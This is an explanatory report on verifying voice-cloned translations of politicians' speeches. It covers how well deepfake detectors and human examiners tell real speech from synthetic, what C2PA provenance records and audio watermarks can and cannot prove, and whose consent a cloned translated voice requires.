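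When a speech is dubbed in a cloned voice, a clause saying that only the original is authentic protects the speaker from being held to a machine's mistake and lets journalists know which version to quote. The clause is fair only if the original is easy to access. A ministry that publishes a Swahili dub of a Portuguese speech with this clause should link to the Portuguese recording and its transcript, or few Swahili speakers will be able to check the dub against the original.

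The clause also shouldn't excuse carelessness. Suppose the minister promises talks in the dub but not in the original speech. The clause correctly establishes that she made no promise, but people who heard the dub still believe she did, and the ministry put those words in her voice. The ministry should publicize the correction as prominently as it did the dub. The clause makes it easy, too, for an office to disown a version it meant its foreign audience to hear, so a reporter who finds the same convenient "error" in several speeches should stop treating it as a translation problem.

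## Can deepfake detectors tell the two apart?

Deepfake detectors can't tell an honest dub from a fabrication, because they estimate whether speech is synthetic, and both are. A perfect detector would flag both the Tamil version of Modi's summit speech and the cloned voices of professors in Operation Overload. Of the four tests (attribution, fidelity, consent and disclosure), a detector directly helps only with disclosure, by showing that a clip presented as a recording is synthetic. Today's detectors are also far from perfect, especially on political speech in languages other than English.

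### How a detector reaches its score

Current detectors have two parts, as King (2026) explains in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*. A feature extractor turns the sound into numbers, and a classifier turns those numbers into a score. Some extractors use formulas that engineers designed to measure how a voice's energy spreads across frequencies. Others use a large neural network that has learned the patterns of speech from genuine recordings. The classifier learns from examples marked genuine or synthetic. The operator picks a threshold and treats any clip scoring above it as synthetic.

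The best detectors essentially look for small flaws in the waveform. They don't compare the words with an earlier speech. The flaws differ between speech generators, so the hardest clips to detect come from generators missing from the training data. King adds that every detector will flag some genuine speech.

Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *What You Read Isn't What You Hear* that changing the wording alone can also shift detectors' scores on synthetic English speech, even though detectors receive only sound.

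Lowering the threshold catches more synthetic clips but flags more genuine ones. Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of synthetic clips missed equals the share of genuine clips flagged. A perfect detector scores 0%, and guessing gives 50%.

### A test on Brazilian politicians

In *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* (2026), Gris, Casanova and colleagues tested detectors on speech from Brazil's Chamber of Deputies. They took 2,000 genuine clips from 40 speakers, balanced by gender and region, and used ten programs to make one deputy's voice say another's words. They also altered parts of genuine clips. The table compares three detectors' results on this material with their results on ASVspoof 2019, a standard benchmark.

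| Detector | Equal error rate, ASVspoof | Equal error rate, Brazil | Synthetic clips flagged, Brazil | Genuine clips flagged, Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.83% | 49.6% | 91% | 90% |
| AASIST-L | 0.99% | 53.9% | 95% | 95% |
| DF-Arena-1B | 1.14% | 33.8% | 75% | 42% |

AASIST and AASIST-L flagged almost every clip, so their flags were uninformative. DF-Arena-1B, a much larger model trained on several languages, did better but still flagged two in five genuine clips.

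The researchers also looked for bias between groups of speakers. DF-Arena-1B's equal error rate differed by 2.9 percentage points between men and women and by 2.3 points between regions. The share of fakes it caught differed by 51.8 points between the voice generators that were easiest and hardest to detect. These two measures can't be compared directly, and 40 speakers are too few to rule out a modest regional bias, but the choice of voice generator clearly mattered a great deal.

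Detector accuracy may vary more between languages than between Brazilian regions. Gris and colleagues cite equal error rates of 31% to 63% for English-trained detectors on Portuguese audiobook speech. In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected clips of 180 public figures in 14 languages from seven platforms. Detectors did markedly worse on these clips than on standard tests. In *BabelFake* (Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach, 2026), the effect of language and demographics varied with the detector and its training data. An office therefore can't assume that a detector that works on the English dub will also work on the Hindi one.

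Ordinary handling of a file can also make a detector flag genuine speech as fake. DF-Arena-1B flagged 98.9% of the genuine Brazilian recordings after a clean-up program had processed them. Its false alarm rate was 18.7% after MP3 compression and 94.8% after OGG compression. WhatsApp voice notes are also OGG files, but their compression may differ from what the researchers used.

DF-Arena-1B did worst on small edits that can reverse a government's position. A language model picked a minimal change that would alter a deputy's meaning, such as turning "approved" into "rejected" or 15% into 51%, and a speech generator replaced only those words in the genuine recording. The detector caught 9% of these clips. This is partly because it analyses only the first four seconds of a clip, but it still caught just 18% when the edit fell within those seconds and 16% when the researchers ran it across the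 whole clip.

### Asking which part is fake

A detector that labels clips only as "real" or "fake" has no label for a genuine recording that software has processed. In *What Counts as Real?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2026) took human speech and synthetic versions of the same sentences, then ran both through software that changes voice quality, for instance by making a voice breathy. They retrained DF-Arena-1B to sort clips into four groups by whether the source was human or synthetic and whether the clip had been processed.

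In one run on 8,000 clips, the detector made only two mistakes about whether a clip had been processed, but it classified 683 of the 2,000 processed human recordings as synthetic. The researchers recommend separate findings on the source of the speech, whether software has processed it, and where. Separate findings would help a broadcaster who has cleaned up a noisy recording of a minister, but they wouldn't settle the case of a dub, because nothing of the minister's original voice remains in the new audio.

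*MOZAIC* (Raza, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can identify which part of a video is fake. Each source clip comes in four versions, with a real or fake picture and a real or fake voice. The best of 12 general-purpose models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the right version 35.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It identified 43.6% of the clips in which only the picture was fake, but just 7.5% of those in which only the voice was. A dub without altered lips is a fake of the voice only, so asking a chatbot whether a politician's voice is real is a poor check.

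Specialised detectors trained on the benchmark reached 98.4%, but the best one fell to 78.3% when the researchers left one face-swapping program out of its training.

Dubbing is also hard to classify under the benchmark's definition of a fake voice. *MOZAIC* counts a voice as real if it still belongs to the original speaker, even if software has rebuilt the sound. That makes sense for its clips, in which the words never change. But applied to cloned speech, the rule would count both a faithful dub and an invented speech in the politician's own voice as real.

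### What listeners can hear

People are not a reliable substitute for software. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 volunteers played an online game in which they judged English clips as real or fake. They correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% in a similar 2021 study. But they correctly identified only 64.1% of the genuine clips, down from 72.7% in 2021, which means they mistook more than a third of real recordings for fakes.

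Müller and Choong attribute the fall to growing distrust of recorded speech. That is plausible, but some of the genuine clips came from collections that did not exist in 2021 and may have been harder to judge. The players had also volunteered for a game about spotting fakes, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary listeners. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to detect, at 61.3%. A detector that ran alongside the game was right about 94.5% of the time, far better than other detectors did in Brazil, though on different material.

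Even professionally trained examiners can miss many synthetic sentences. In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) worked with two of the three people in the Czech Republic who routinely compare voices for criminal cases. In full-length fakes from YourTTS, an older open-source program, the two examiners recognised 94% of the synthetic sentences in English and 84% in Czech. For a 2024 version of ElevenLabs, the figures were 65% in English and 63% in Czech.

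The Czech averages combine two examiners who made opposite kinds of errors. One judged all 16 genuine sentences correctly but recognised only 4 of the 16 sentences in the full ElevenLabs fakes. The other recognised all 16 of these fake sentences but accepted only 5 of the 16 genuine ones. Neither was highly confident about any wrong answer, so an examiner's stated uncertainty deserves attention.

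### Matching a voice to its owner

Speaker verification instead checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person. Like a cloning program, the software turns genuine recordings of the person into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It does the same with the disputed clip and compares the two lists, often by cosine similarity. If the similarity passes a threshold, the software reports a match.

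A cloning program is designed to produce that match. Yang, Zhang and colleagues therefore argue in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) that even a very close match doesn't show that the person spoke. They also point out that embeddings reflect language, microphone and speaking style as well as identity. Milei's Spanish and his English dub could therefore be less similar merely because the languages differ.

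Forensic examiners usually express a voice comparison as a likelihood ratio:

LR = probability of the evidence if the speaker is the same ÷ probability of the evidence if the speakers are different

A likelihood ratio of 30 means that the similarities and differences are 30 times more probable if the same person is speaking in both recordings than if two different people are. Malinka and colleagues had one examiner analyse 20 Czech recordings with the usual casework software, after warning the examiner that some might be synthetic. The four genuine recordings received ratios from 3.1 to 388. Two of the four recordings made entirely with ElevenLabs scored 32.7 and 14.9, within that range, and the examiner did not flag either as possibly synthetic. The examiner also missed three of the four recordings in which ElevenLabs had supplied one sentence out of four. With one examiner and 20 recordings,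 the study is too small to show how often such errors occur.

Cloned voices often differ slightly from the originals, and verification software can sometimes detect this. Gerstner (2026), in *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting*, used TitaNet, a verification model trained only on real speech, to compare clips with genuine recordings of the same person. Given a random pair of one genuine clip and one fake, it scored the genuine clip as the closer match about 91% of the time for online deepfakes of celebrities and politicians, and 98% of the time for a set of newly made clones. This is still a test for synthetic speech, so it has the same problem with honest dubs.

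### Who is driving the voice?

Gerstner, a researcher at the US National Security Agency, comes closest to addressing the problem of honest cloning. Her second experiment starts from audio already known to be synthetic and tries to identify the "driver", the person whose speech supplied the words and the manner of speaking. A copy of Anna's voice counts as authorised use if Anna is the driver, but not if Ben is.

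Gerstner made voice clones of 46 people, each driven by the person it copied and by all the others. The unmodified TitaNet went by the sound of the voice, so it accepted Ben's words in Anna's cloned voice as Anna's. She then retrained it on 40 of the people to group clips by driver instead. She describes the results for the remaining six as promising, but they are a long way from a usable product.

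The method doesn't transfer easily to translation. In a cascade system, the speech generator works from translated text, so there may be no driver to identify. A system that carries over the politician's intonation might preserve enough of their manner for the method to work, but Gerstner mentions translation only as a future use and did not test it.

Identifying the driver also doesn't establish consent. If enough of Milei's delivery survived in his English clip, the method would count it as authorised, although there is no sign that his office approved it. An office might also have an interpreter read a translation and then convert the interpreter's voice into the minister's. The method would reject that clip even though the minister had approved it.

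### How many flags would point to a fabrication?

Even a good detector's flags are often wrong when the thing it looks for is rare. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 90% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. If 1% of all items are synthetic, only about 48% of the flagged items will be. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar example for fraud, in which only 8.3% of alarms are correct when one interaction in a thousand is an attack.

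Dubbing adds a further difficulty, because many of the correct flags are for harmless clips. Suppose a monitoring team collects 10,000 clips of politicians speaking. All the numbers in this example are invented, except that the last row of the table borrows DF-Arena-1B's approximate rates from Brazil. Of the clips, 9,000 are genuine recordings, 950 are honest dubs and 50 are fabrications. The share of flags that point to a fabrication is:

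share = (F × c) ÷ ((F + D) × c + G × a)

F, D and G are the numbers of fabrications, dubs and genuine recordings, c is the share of synthetic clips the detector catches, and a is the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. For a detector that catches 90% and wrongly flags 5%, this gives (50 × 0.9) ÷ (1,000 × 0.9 + 9,000 × 0.05), which is 45 ÷ 1,350, or 3.3%.

| Detector | Genuine recordings flagged | Honest dubs flagged | Fabrications flagged | Flags that are fabrications |
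|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 450 | 855 | 45 | 3.3% |
| Catches 75%, wrongly flags 42% | 3,780 | about 713 | about 38 | 0.8% |

A better detector can't raise the share above 5%, because only 5% of the synthetic clips are fabrications. If the 1,000 synthetic clips were split evenly between dubs and fabrications, the ceiling would be 50%. Nobody has published a reliable count of the real mix, which probably varies a lot between countries, and between ordinary weeks and the last days of a campaign.

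The calculation also assumes that detectors catch dubs and fabrications equally often. The experiments on Brazilian deputies, *MOZAIC*, the Czech examiners' recordings, the listening game and Gerstner's clones did not include translated speech, so they do not test this assumption.

A larger share of the flagged clips will be fabrications if the team first sets aside the clips that their publishers present as AI translations. If that removes all 950 dubs, every clip the perfect detector flags is a fabrication, while the detector in the middle row flags 495 clips, of which 45 (9%) are fabrications. Reducing false alarms on genuine speech then becomes worthwhile. But a fabricator can also describe a clip as a translation. The team would then set that clip aside, and only a search for the original speech would find it.

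### Where a detector still helps

Detection is most useful when someone presents synthetic audio as an original recording. Before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fabricated recording seemed to capture the opposition leader Michal Šimečka discussing electoral manipulation with a journalist. Before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, robocalls using a copy of Joe Biden's voice discouraged people from voting. Yang and colleagues mention both cases. Nobody presented either clip as a translation, so reliable evidence that it was synthetic would have been enough to show it was not genuine.

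By the same reasoning, detectors can help check a translation if the checker runs them on the supposed original instead of the dub. An uploader who invents an English speech for Traoré could also fake a clip of him saying it in French and link to that as the source. Because the French clip is presented as a recording, signs of synthesis in it would matter. An independent recording of the event is still better evidence, particularly if the fabricator has changed only a word or two.

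Before trusting a flag, a checker should run the same detector on known genuine recordings of the politician, with sound quality and compression similar to the disputed clip's. If it flags four out of ten of these, as DF-Arena-1B did in Brazil, a flag on the disputed clip means little. For court cases, Malinka and colleagues recommend a stricter version, in which the laboratory validates the detector on material like the evidence and reports the speaker's identity and the recording's origin separately. If the laboratory can't obtain suitable material, it should call the origin inconclusive.

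A low score doesn't authenticate a clip, since the generator may be one the detector wasn't trained on. A watermark, if the generator added one, can give firmer evidence of synthesis. Politicians can also use a single false alarm to disown a genuine recording. Newsrooms should therefore not publish a score such as "87% likely AI" without stating which recording they tested, how the detector performed on genuine speech by the same person, and whether they found the original.

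## What can a signed provenance record prove?

A signed provenance record can prove who signed a file, that nobody has altered the file since, and which original the signer named as its source. It can't prove that the translated words match the original. The software that made the file writes down what it did and signs the result, whereas a detector estimates a clip's history from its sound.

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a Linux Foundation project with more than 300 participating organisations, institutions and individuals, according to C2PA (2025). Viewers see its records labelled "Content Credentials". Signing is voluntary, so a missing record is no reason to call a clip fake.

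### What a manifest contains

C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, divides the data attached to a file, called a manifest, into three parts. The assertions are statements about the file, such as which edits the software made. The claim lists those assertions. The claim signature is a digital signature on the claim, so nobody can change the list unnoticed.

The system depends on hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and changing even one byte of the data gives a completely different code. The claim contains a hash of each assertion, and the signer signs the claim with a private key:

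signature = Sign(private key, claim)

Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which a certificate links to the signer's name. Secure websites and signed PDFs use the same kind of certificate.

Every standard manifest needs a "hard binding", an assertion containing a hash of the file. If someone replaces a word in the audio, the file no longer matches the hash. The calculation skips the bytes that hold the manifest, because a manifest can't contain a hash of itself. For some formats it may also skip the file's ordinary metadata, so someone could change a title or caption stored there without breaking the binding.

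Every standard manifest also needs a list of actions, which starts with `c2pa.created` for a new file or `c2pa.opened` for an existing one. A program that generates a speech from a typed script should record `c2pa.created` and mark the source as generative AI. A program that dubs a recording should record `c2pa.opened` and name the recording as a parent "ingredient", C2PA's term for an earlier file that this one came from. These records would distinguish the two clips, which a detector can't do because both would sound equally synthetic.

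### A manifest for a dubbed speech

Suppose the minister gives her speech about talks in English, and her office dubs it into Arabic. The dubbing tool could attach the manifest below. It follows the notation in the Content Authenticity Initiative's developer guide, *Writing assertions and actions*, but omits a few details.

```json
{
  "title": "talks-speech-arabic.mp4",
  "claim_generator_info": [{ "name": "Example Dubbing Tool" }],
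  "ingredients": [{
    "title": "talks-speech-english.mp4",
    "instance_id": "original-speech-001",
    "relationship": "parentOf"
  }],
  "assertions": [{
    "label": "c2pa.actions.v2",
    "created": true,
    "data": {
      "actions": [
        { "action": "c2pa.opened",
          "parameters": { "ingredientIds": ["original-speech-001"] } },
        { "action": "c2pa.translated",
          "parameters": { "sourceLanguage": "en",
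                          "targetLanguage": "ar" } },
        { "action": "c2pa.dubbed",
          "digitalSourceType": "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia" }
      ],
      "allActionsIncluded": true
    }
  }]
}
```

The `c2pa.opened` action refers to the English recording by its identifier. `c2pa.translated` records the change from English to Arabic, using standard language codes. `c2pa.dubbed` records a change to the audio. Its source type describes a mix of AI-generated and other media, which fits a synthetic voice over a real picture. A real file gives the source type as a full web address. The tool adds the hard binding and the signature when it signs the file. If the tool had also redrawn the minister's lips, the list would need another action, such as `c2pa.edited`.

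The last field, `allActionsIncluded`, records whether the tool declares its list of actions complete. Suppose someone cut the end of the minister's sentence, removing the ceasefire condition. An accurate record would list `c2pa.trimmed`. If that action is missing from a list declared complete, the signer has in effect denied making the cut. Without that declaration, the missing action doesn't indicate whether a cut was made.

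Under version 2.2 of the standard, from May 2025, software could leave this field out, and a reader could then assume that unlisted actions had taken place. The next version, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), recommends filling it in. According to a comment in Google's (2026) code library for version 2.4, the field is required for conformance. Its value can still be "false", so a file can conform to the standard even if its list of actions is marked as incomplete.

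The line `"created": true` matters just as much, because C2PA attributes "created" assertions to the signer but treats "gathered" ones as information the signer merely passes on. The Content Authenticity Initiative's software treats every assertion except the hard binding as gathered unless the developer changes the settings. A dub could therefore have a valid signature even though the signer never vouched for its `c2pa.translated` action.

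### Checking the record step by step

Someone who receives the Arabic file can open it in a verifier, a program that reads manifests. In the order that the specification sets out, the verifier does the following:

1. It finds the active manifest, the last one in the file, which describes the current version.
2. It checks the signature on the claim, and whether the signer's certificate comes from an authority on a trust list.
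3. It checks any time-stamp, and whether the certificate was still good when the signer used it.
4. It recalculates the hash of each assertion and compares it with the claim.
5. It checks the ingredients, including the English original's own manifest if there is one.
6. It recalculates the hash of the file and compares it with the hard binding.

Verifiers report these results as short codes. *【C2PA】ffmpegで変換して署名する* (mohhh-ok, 2025), a post about converting and signing video, reproduces the output for a manifest from Truepic, which sells authentication tools. The output includes `claimSignature.validated` for a valid signature, `timeStamp.validated` for a valid time-stamp, and `assertion.hashedURI.match` for an assertion that matches the claim. None of these codes describes what the content means.

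The table shows how the checks would deal with various kinds of interference.

| What someone does | Result |
|---|---|
| Replaces a word in the dub after signing | The file doesn't match the hard binding |
| Edits the manifest to name a different original | The assertion doesn't match the claim |
| Alters the dub and signs it with a home-made certificate | The signature works, but the signer isn't on the trust list |
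| Removes the manifest | There is nothing to check |
| Turns "we may hold talks" into "we will hold talks" before signing | Every check passes |
| Invents the Arabic speech and lists the English recording as its parent | Every check passes |

The last two rows matter most for translation. If a user inserts a sentence while correcting the translated text, the tool will still record that an English video was translated into Arabic.

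### What follows from a valid record

A C2PA verifier establishes only that the record is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it, that it belongs to this file, and that the signer is on a known list. Versions 2.2 and 2.3 of the C2PA specification both quote a guiding principle that C2PA's specifications should not provide "value judgments" about whether provenance data is "good" or "bad". C2PA's 2025 explanatory paper also rules out any judgement on whether the data is "true", which is more relevant to translation.

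Since version 2.0 of the C2PA standard, released in January 2024, C2PA's own trust list has covered certificates for hardware and software, and the core standard has no longer treated people and organisations as actors. The signer of the Arabic dub will therefore often be the dubbing tool. Everyone who uses that tool gets the same signature, including the minister's staff and people trying to embarrass her. A valid signature from a dubbing company is evidence that its software made the file, but not that the minister's office approved the translation.

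The link to the original is also a claim by the signer. If the English recording has its own manifest, the dub's record can include it, and a checker can see who signed the original. But the verifier can test a hard binding only for the file it is given, so someone has to obtain the English file and check it too to confirm that the original is the minister's speech. If the original was never signed, the record may contain little more than a file name, an identifier and a thumbnail, all of which a fabricator can supply.

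An office that wants its dubs to be checkable should therefore sign the original first, on the day of the speech, with a trusted time-stamp. An outside authority issues the stamp, which shows that this exact file existed at that time. Anyone who later fakes an English "original" to support an invented translation cannot get an earlier stamp for it. The date in an action's `when` field doesn't provide the same proof, because the software fills it in without any outside check. A time-stamp also keeps the record valid after the signing certificate expires, which matters for speeches that people will quote for decades.

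A signature on a false translation is still somewhat useful because it is evidence against whoever signed it. If the minister's office signs a dub in which she promises talks, it can't later blame an anonymous uploader. That is probably the best reason for offices to sign translations themselves, though it may also make some of them unwilling to sign.

### Adding a transcript, a reviewer or a score

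The standard has no field for translation quality, but it lets anyone define custom assertions under their own label. An office could create one containing the English transcript, the Arabic text, the checker's name and the date of the check. The manifest can also hold whole files, including text files. Google's version 2.4 library lets an action refer to related assertions, so a `c2pa.translated` action could probably refer to the transcript used for the translation.

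The English transcript and its Arabic translation would be the most useful addition to the record. An English-speaking journalist could compare the transcript with the recording, an Arabic speaker could compare the translation with the dub, and a bilingual colleague would only need to compare the two texts. The signature would stop the office from quietly changing either text after a complaint. Software that doesn't recognise the custom label would probably ignore it, so the office should also publish both texts on its website.

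A quality score would add much less. A high score can hide a critical error, and the signature proves only that somebody recorded the number. The signature might even make the score look more authoritative than it is. An office that includes a score should name the scoring method and attach the list of errors.

A separate specification, the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*, can be used to add the reviewer's name. It lets a person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and tie that identity to the file and, if they wish, to particular assertions. The minister's office could use it to sign the Arabic dub in its own name, alongside the dubbing tool's signature, which would come close to a signed statement that the translation is authorised. The specification covers work produced by the signer or on the signer's behalf, so it suits an outside reviewer who only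 checked the dub less well, but that reviewer could sign the assertion that contains their own report.

An identity assertion is better than typing the reviewer's name into a field because the reviewer vouches for the information. Under the Content Authenticity Initiative's guidance, information that a human enters belongs among the gathered assertions, which the signer doesn't vouch for.

The office doesn't have to finish all this before publication. C2PA's guidance for implementers describes "update manifests", which add statements to a file without changing its content. A ministry could publish a dub on Monday and add the reviewer's signed report on Wednesday. Copies downloaded on Monday wouldn't include the report.

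Naming reviewers can also put them in danger. Masnick, in *c2pa*, retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker wants to pass footage to investigative reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. A translator who checks a dissident's speech, or finds an error in a dictator's, faces a similar risk. An organisation can sign instead of the individual. C2PA also lets a later signer redact some assertions, leaving a note that something was removed and why, for example because it contained personal information.

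### When the record goes missing

Many records will never reach the audience. Social media platforms routinely resize and re-encode videos, which changes the file's bytes even when nobody can see a difference. Unless the platform writes a new record declaring what it did, the old one disappears or stops matching the file. Even a platform that writes a new record may not show it to viewers. A malicious uploader can also get rid of the original record by uploading a screen recording of the video.

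C2PA's remedy is a "soft binding", a way to recognise the content after its bytes have changed. The publisher stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository and may also hide a watermark in the file that identifies that copy. Slides by C2PA (2024) describe a browser that detects the watermark and retrieves the stripped record from the cloud. If there is no watermark, software can compute a fingerprint, a summary of how the content looks or sounds, and search the repository for similar ones. Fingerprint searches return near matches, so C2PA recommends that a person review the results.

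Dubbing makes fingerprints and watermarks less reliable than they are for photographs. A dub without altered lips has the same picture as the original speech, and so does a fabrication that uses the same footage. A picture fingerprint could match all three. A watermark in the original's picture may well survive in the fabrication, and a search would then return the minister's genuine, signed record for a clip with words she never said.

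The hard binding doesn't resolve this, because it will fail both for the fabrication and for an honest copy that a platform has compressed. A careful verifier would present a recovered record as "this footage resembles a file the ministry signed" and link to that file. The link is still very helpful to a fact-checker, because it leads straight to the original speech. But showing ordinary viewers a ministry's name next to a fabricated clip could be worse than showing them no record.

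Watermarking the sound as well as the picture would reduce the problem. A new voice track won't contain the watermark from the ministry's audio, so a clip with only the picture watermark would be suspect. But every honest dub by an outsider would also have only the picture watermark, as would a genuine copy whose audio watermark had been lost.

### How well do audio watermarks survive?

AudioSeal, which Meta released in 2024, adds a faint signal to speech. Its detector checks a recording moment by moment, so it can find a synthetic sentence inside an otherwise genuine speech. The signal can also carry a 16-bit message, which has 65,536 possible values. That is enough to identify a dubbing company or a ministry but far too few to give every clip its own number. Google DeepMind's SynthID is a family of watermarks for several media, and Google has said that SynthID marks the speech its Gemini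 models generate.

In tests published in 2025, none of the leading academic watermarking schemes, including AudioSeal, withstood every distortion. The watermarks usually remained readable after light noise or ordinary compression. Changes in pitch or speed removed many of them, as did neural codecs, which compress speech into a compact code and then generate the sound again. Designers have since trained watermarks to resist such attacks, but other researchers have kept finding new attacks. Outsiders know less about SynthID's audio version because Google has not opened it to the same kind of testing.

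Dubbing tools apply some of these distortions themselves when they fit the new voice to the video. A company that watermarks the raw voice risks damaging the mark in its own editing, so it should add the watermark last. Translating a dub again does more damage because the second tool generates a new voice. If someone makes a French dub from the Arabic one, the Arabic dub's watermark will almost certainly be gone.

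Finding a watermark is therefore much better evidence than failing to find one, but a detected mark can still mislead. AudioSeal is open source, so anyone can add its mark to a genuine recording. A politician's supporters could mark a real but embarrassing speech and then cite the mark as evidence that it is synthetic. SynthID is harder to misuse this way because Google controls the software that adds the mark.

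A watermark that only signals "AI-generated" has the same limitation as a detector, since honest dubs and fabrications both contain it. It is more informative when it links to a manifest with a parent recording, or when the company that added it can look up which account made the clip and what text the user supplied. Laws that require machine-readable marks on synthetic audio will lead to more marked clips but won't remove this limitation.

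### Signing what the speaker said

A C2PA hard binding protects a particular file. Some researchers have tried to protect the speech itself, so that people can check recordings made by anyone in the audience. In 2023 Irtaza Shahid and Nirupam Roy of the University of Maryland presented TalkLock, which computes information from the speaker's voice as they talk and shows it in a changing QR code beside them. Anyone who films the speech also films the code, and software can later compare the two to find where somebody has altered the words.

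VeriLight, which researchers at Columbia University described in 2025, instead uses a projector at the venue to add a flicker of light that cameras record but people don't notice. The flicker encodes signed information about who is speaking and how their face is moving, so a video with a swapped face or redrawn lips won't match it.

Neither method can verify a translation. If a TalkLock speech were dubbed into Arabic, the new audio would not match the code computed from the English voice, and the same would be true of an invented speech over the same picture. VeriLight would reject an honest dub with altered lips. If the lips were unaltered, it could accept either an honest dub or a fabrication, because the face is genuine. Both methods could still show a checker that the picture comes from a real event, and a QR code could also contain a link to the official transcript.

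Signing the meaning instead of the sound seems the natural next step. The office could run the original sentence through a model that turns meaning into a list of numbers, as quality estimation does, and sign the list. A verifier would run the translation through the same model and accept it if the two lists were similar enough:

accept if similarity(original, translation) ≥ t

The threshold t is hard to choose. It has to be low enough to accept every fair way of saying the sentence in Arabic, but then it is likely to accept some unfair ones too. When ranking pairs, software scores for single translated sentences agree with people only about 60% to 65% of the time. This check would be no better than the quality estimator inside it, and the signature would prove only that nobody had changed the numbers.

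A signed transcript is cruder but more reliable. It gives courts and newspapers a fixed, readable record of what the minister said. Somebody still has to compare the translation with it, because a signature cannot show whether the two match.

### Who signs speeches so far

Adoption of C2PA is growing quickly by its own figures. In February 2026, C2PA (2026) announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. That is far more than the 300 or so in the 2025 paper, probably because it includes affiliates. Neither figure shows how many speeches or translations of speeches have been signed.

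Governments have so far recommended the technology more than they have used it on speeches. The US National Security Agency and partner agencies published guidance on Content Credentials in January 2025. A year earlier, an adviser in Joe Biden's White House had said that staff were looking for a way to sign official videos cryptographically. Signed recordings of leaders' speeches still appear to be rare, even though signatures would be most useful on them.

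In 2024, the BBC began attaching Content Credentials to some of the material its BBC Verify team had checked. 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, reports on a media provenance summit in Tokyo. People once hoped that C2PA, the standard behind Content Credentials, would expose fakes, but the report argues that its main use is now to prove that real footage is real, because generated video can look entirely real. It supports this with the experience of Ukraine's wartime public broadcaster. It also notes that broadcasters in Japan can't carry C2PA data in the over-the-air signal.

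Live speeches were another gap until recently, when version 2.3 of the standard added support for live video. The broadcaster signs the stream in short segments, and a viewer's software can check each one as it arrives. A live translation channel could in principle be signed the same way, but each segment would be signed before anyone had checked the translation.

OpenAI, whose software produces synthetic speech, joined C2PA's steering committee in May 2024 (OpenAI, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*) and now has a public verification tool. ElevenLabs, which dubbed the Zelensky interview, has also joined C2PA. Membership doesn't guarantee that a given dub will have a manifest, or that the manifest will mention translation. Adobe's open-source C2PA library has fields for the source and target languages, but its predefined list of action names includes neither `c2pa.translated`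 nor `c2pa.dubbed` (docs.rs, *c2pa 0.79.4*). Developers can type in the names themselves, though the omission suggests that few have needed to.

An office choosing a dubbing supplier can check whether the supplier's product is on C2PA's public list of products that have passed its conformance programme, which began in late 2025. It should also ask for a sample file and open it in a verifier to see whether the original is listed as a parent, whether the translation is among the actions attributed to the signer, and whose name is on the signature.

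## Whose consent does a translated voice need?

A voice-cloned translation of an official speech raises three questions of consent: whether the speaker agreed to have her voice copied, to have this speech translated, and to have this translation released. Laws and company rules mostly cover voice copying. For officials, consent to release matters most, because they have to answer for words in a language they may not speak.

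### Three consents

| Consent | What the speaker agrees to | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| To clone | A named organisation may copy her voice | Someone else controls what her voice says |
| To translate | It may use the copy for this speech, in these languages | The speech reaches people in a language she chose not to use |
| To release | This finished file may go out in her name | She answers for a sentence that nobody checked |

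Agreeing to one of these doesn't imply agreeing to the others. Even if Zelensky's silence counted as consent to Fridman's copy of his voice, he had already declined to give the interview in Russian. A Russian dub therefore needed separate consent, which nobody asked him for on air.

Automatic dubbing can reduce all three consents to one setting. If YouTube dubs a ministry's videos by default, the ministry may have simply left the feature on. Siddaramaiah had even less say over the Meta translation that wrongly announced his death.

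Consent to clone a voice should also have an end date, because a ministry can still have the copy after the minister leaves office. A written agreement can specify who may hold the copy, what they may use it for and when they must delete it. That won't stop strangers from cloning her voice, since they need only a few seconds of public audio, but it makes someone responsible if the ministry's own copy leaks.

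### Approving words the speaker can't understand

A minister who doesn't know Arabic can't check an Arabic dub of her speech before it goes out, the way she can check a press release in her own language. Arabic speakers will still hear the dub's promises in her voice.

The minister therefore has to rely on someone else's check when she consents to the dub's release. Patients do something similar when they agree to surgery they can't judge themselves, after a doctor explains the risks. The minister could approve the transcript of what she said, and a bilingual reviewer could report in her language who checked the dub, what they changed and which phrases remain doubtful. A speech dubbed into 11 languages would need 11 of these reports.

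To avoid delays, two of the three approvals can be standing permissions. An official can agree once, for a whole term, to let her office clone her voice and translate her public speeches into a list of languages. Only the release of each translation needs a separate decision, which she can delegate to a named official.

With live translation, the speaker can only accept the risk of mistranslation in advance. Posting the recording afterwards is a separate release. Modi's live-dubbed summit speech went up on his own accounts after the event, so his office had a chance to check each version first.

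### Do officials get a veto?

Newspapers translate ministers' words every day without asking permission. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, lets countries exclude political speeches from copyright, and works that US federal officials create as part of their jobs have no copyright in the United States. A public official therefore usually has little power to prevent translation, and should have little. Some people would extend this to the official's voice, arguing that it merely delivers public words.

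The opposing argument is that a cloned voice, unlike the words alone, gives the impression that the politician took part, chose to address these listeners in their language, and stands behind this version. A label weakens that impression, but only for people who see it.

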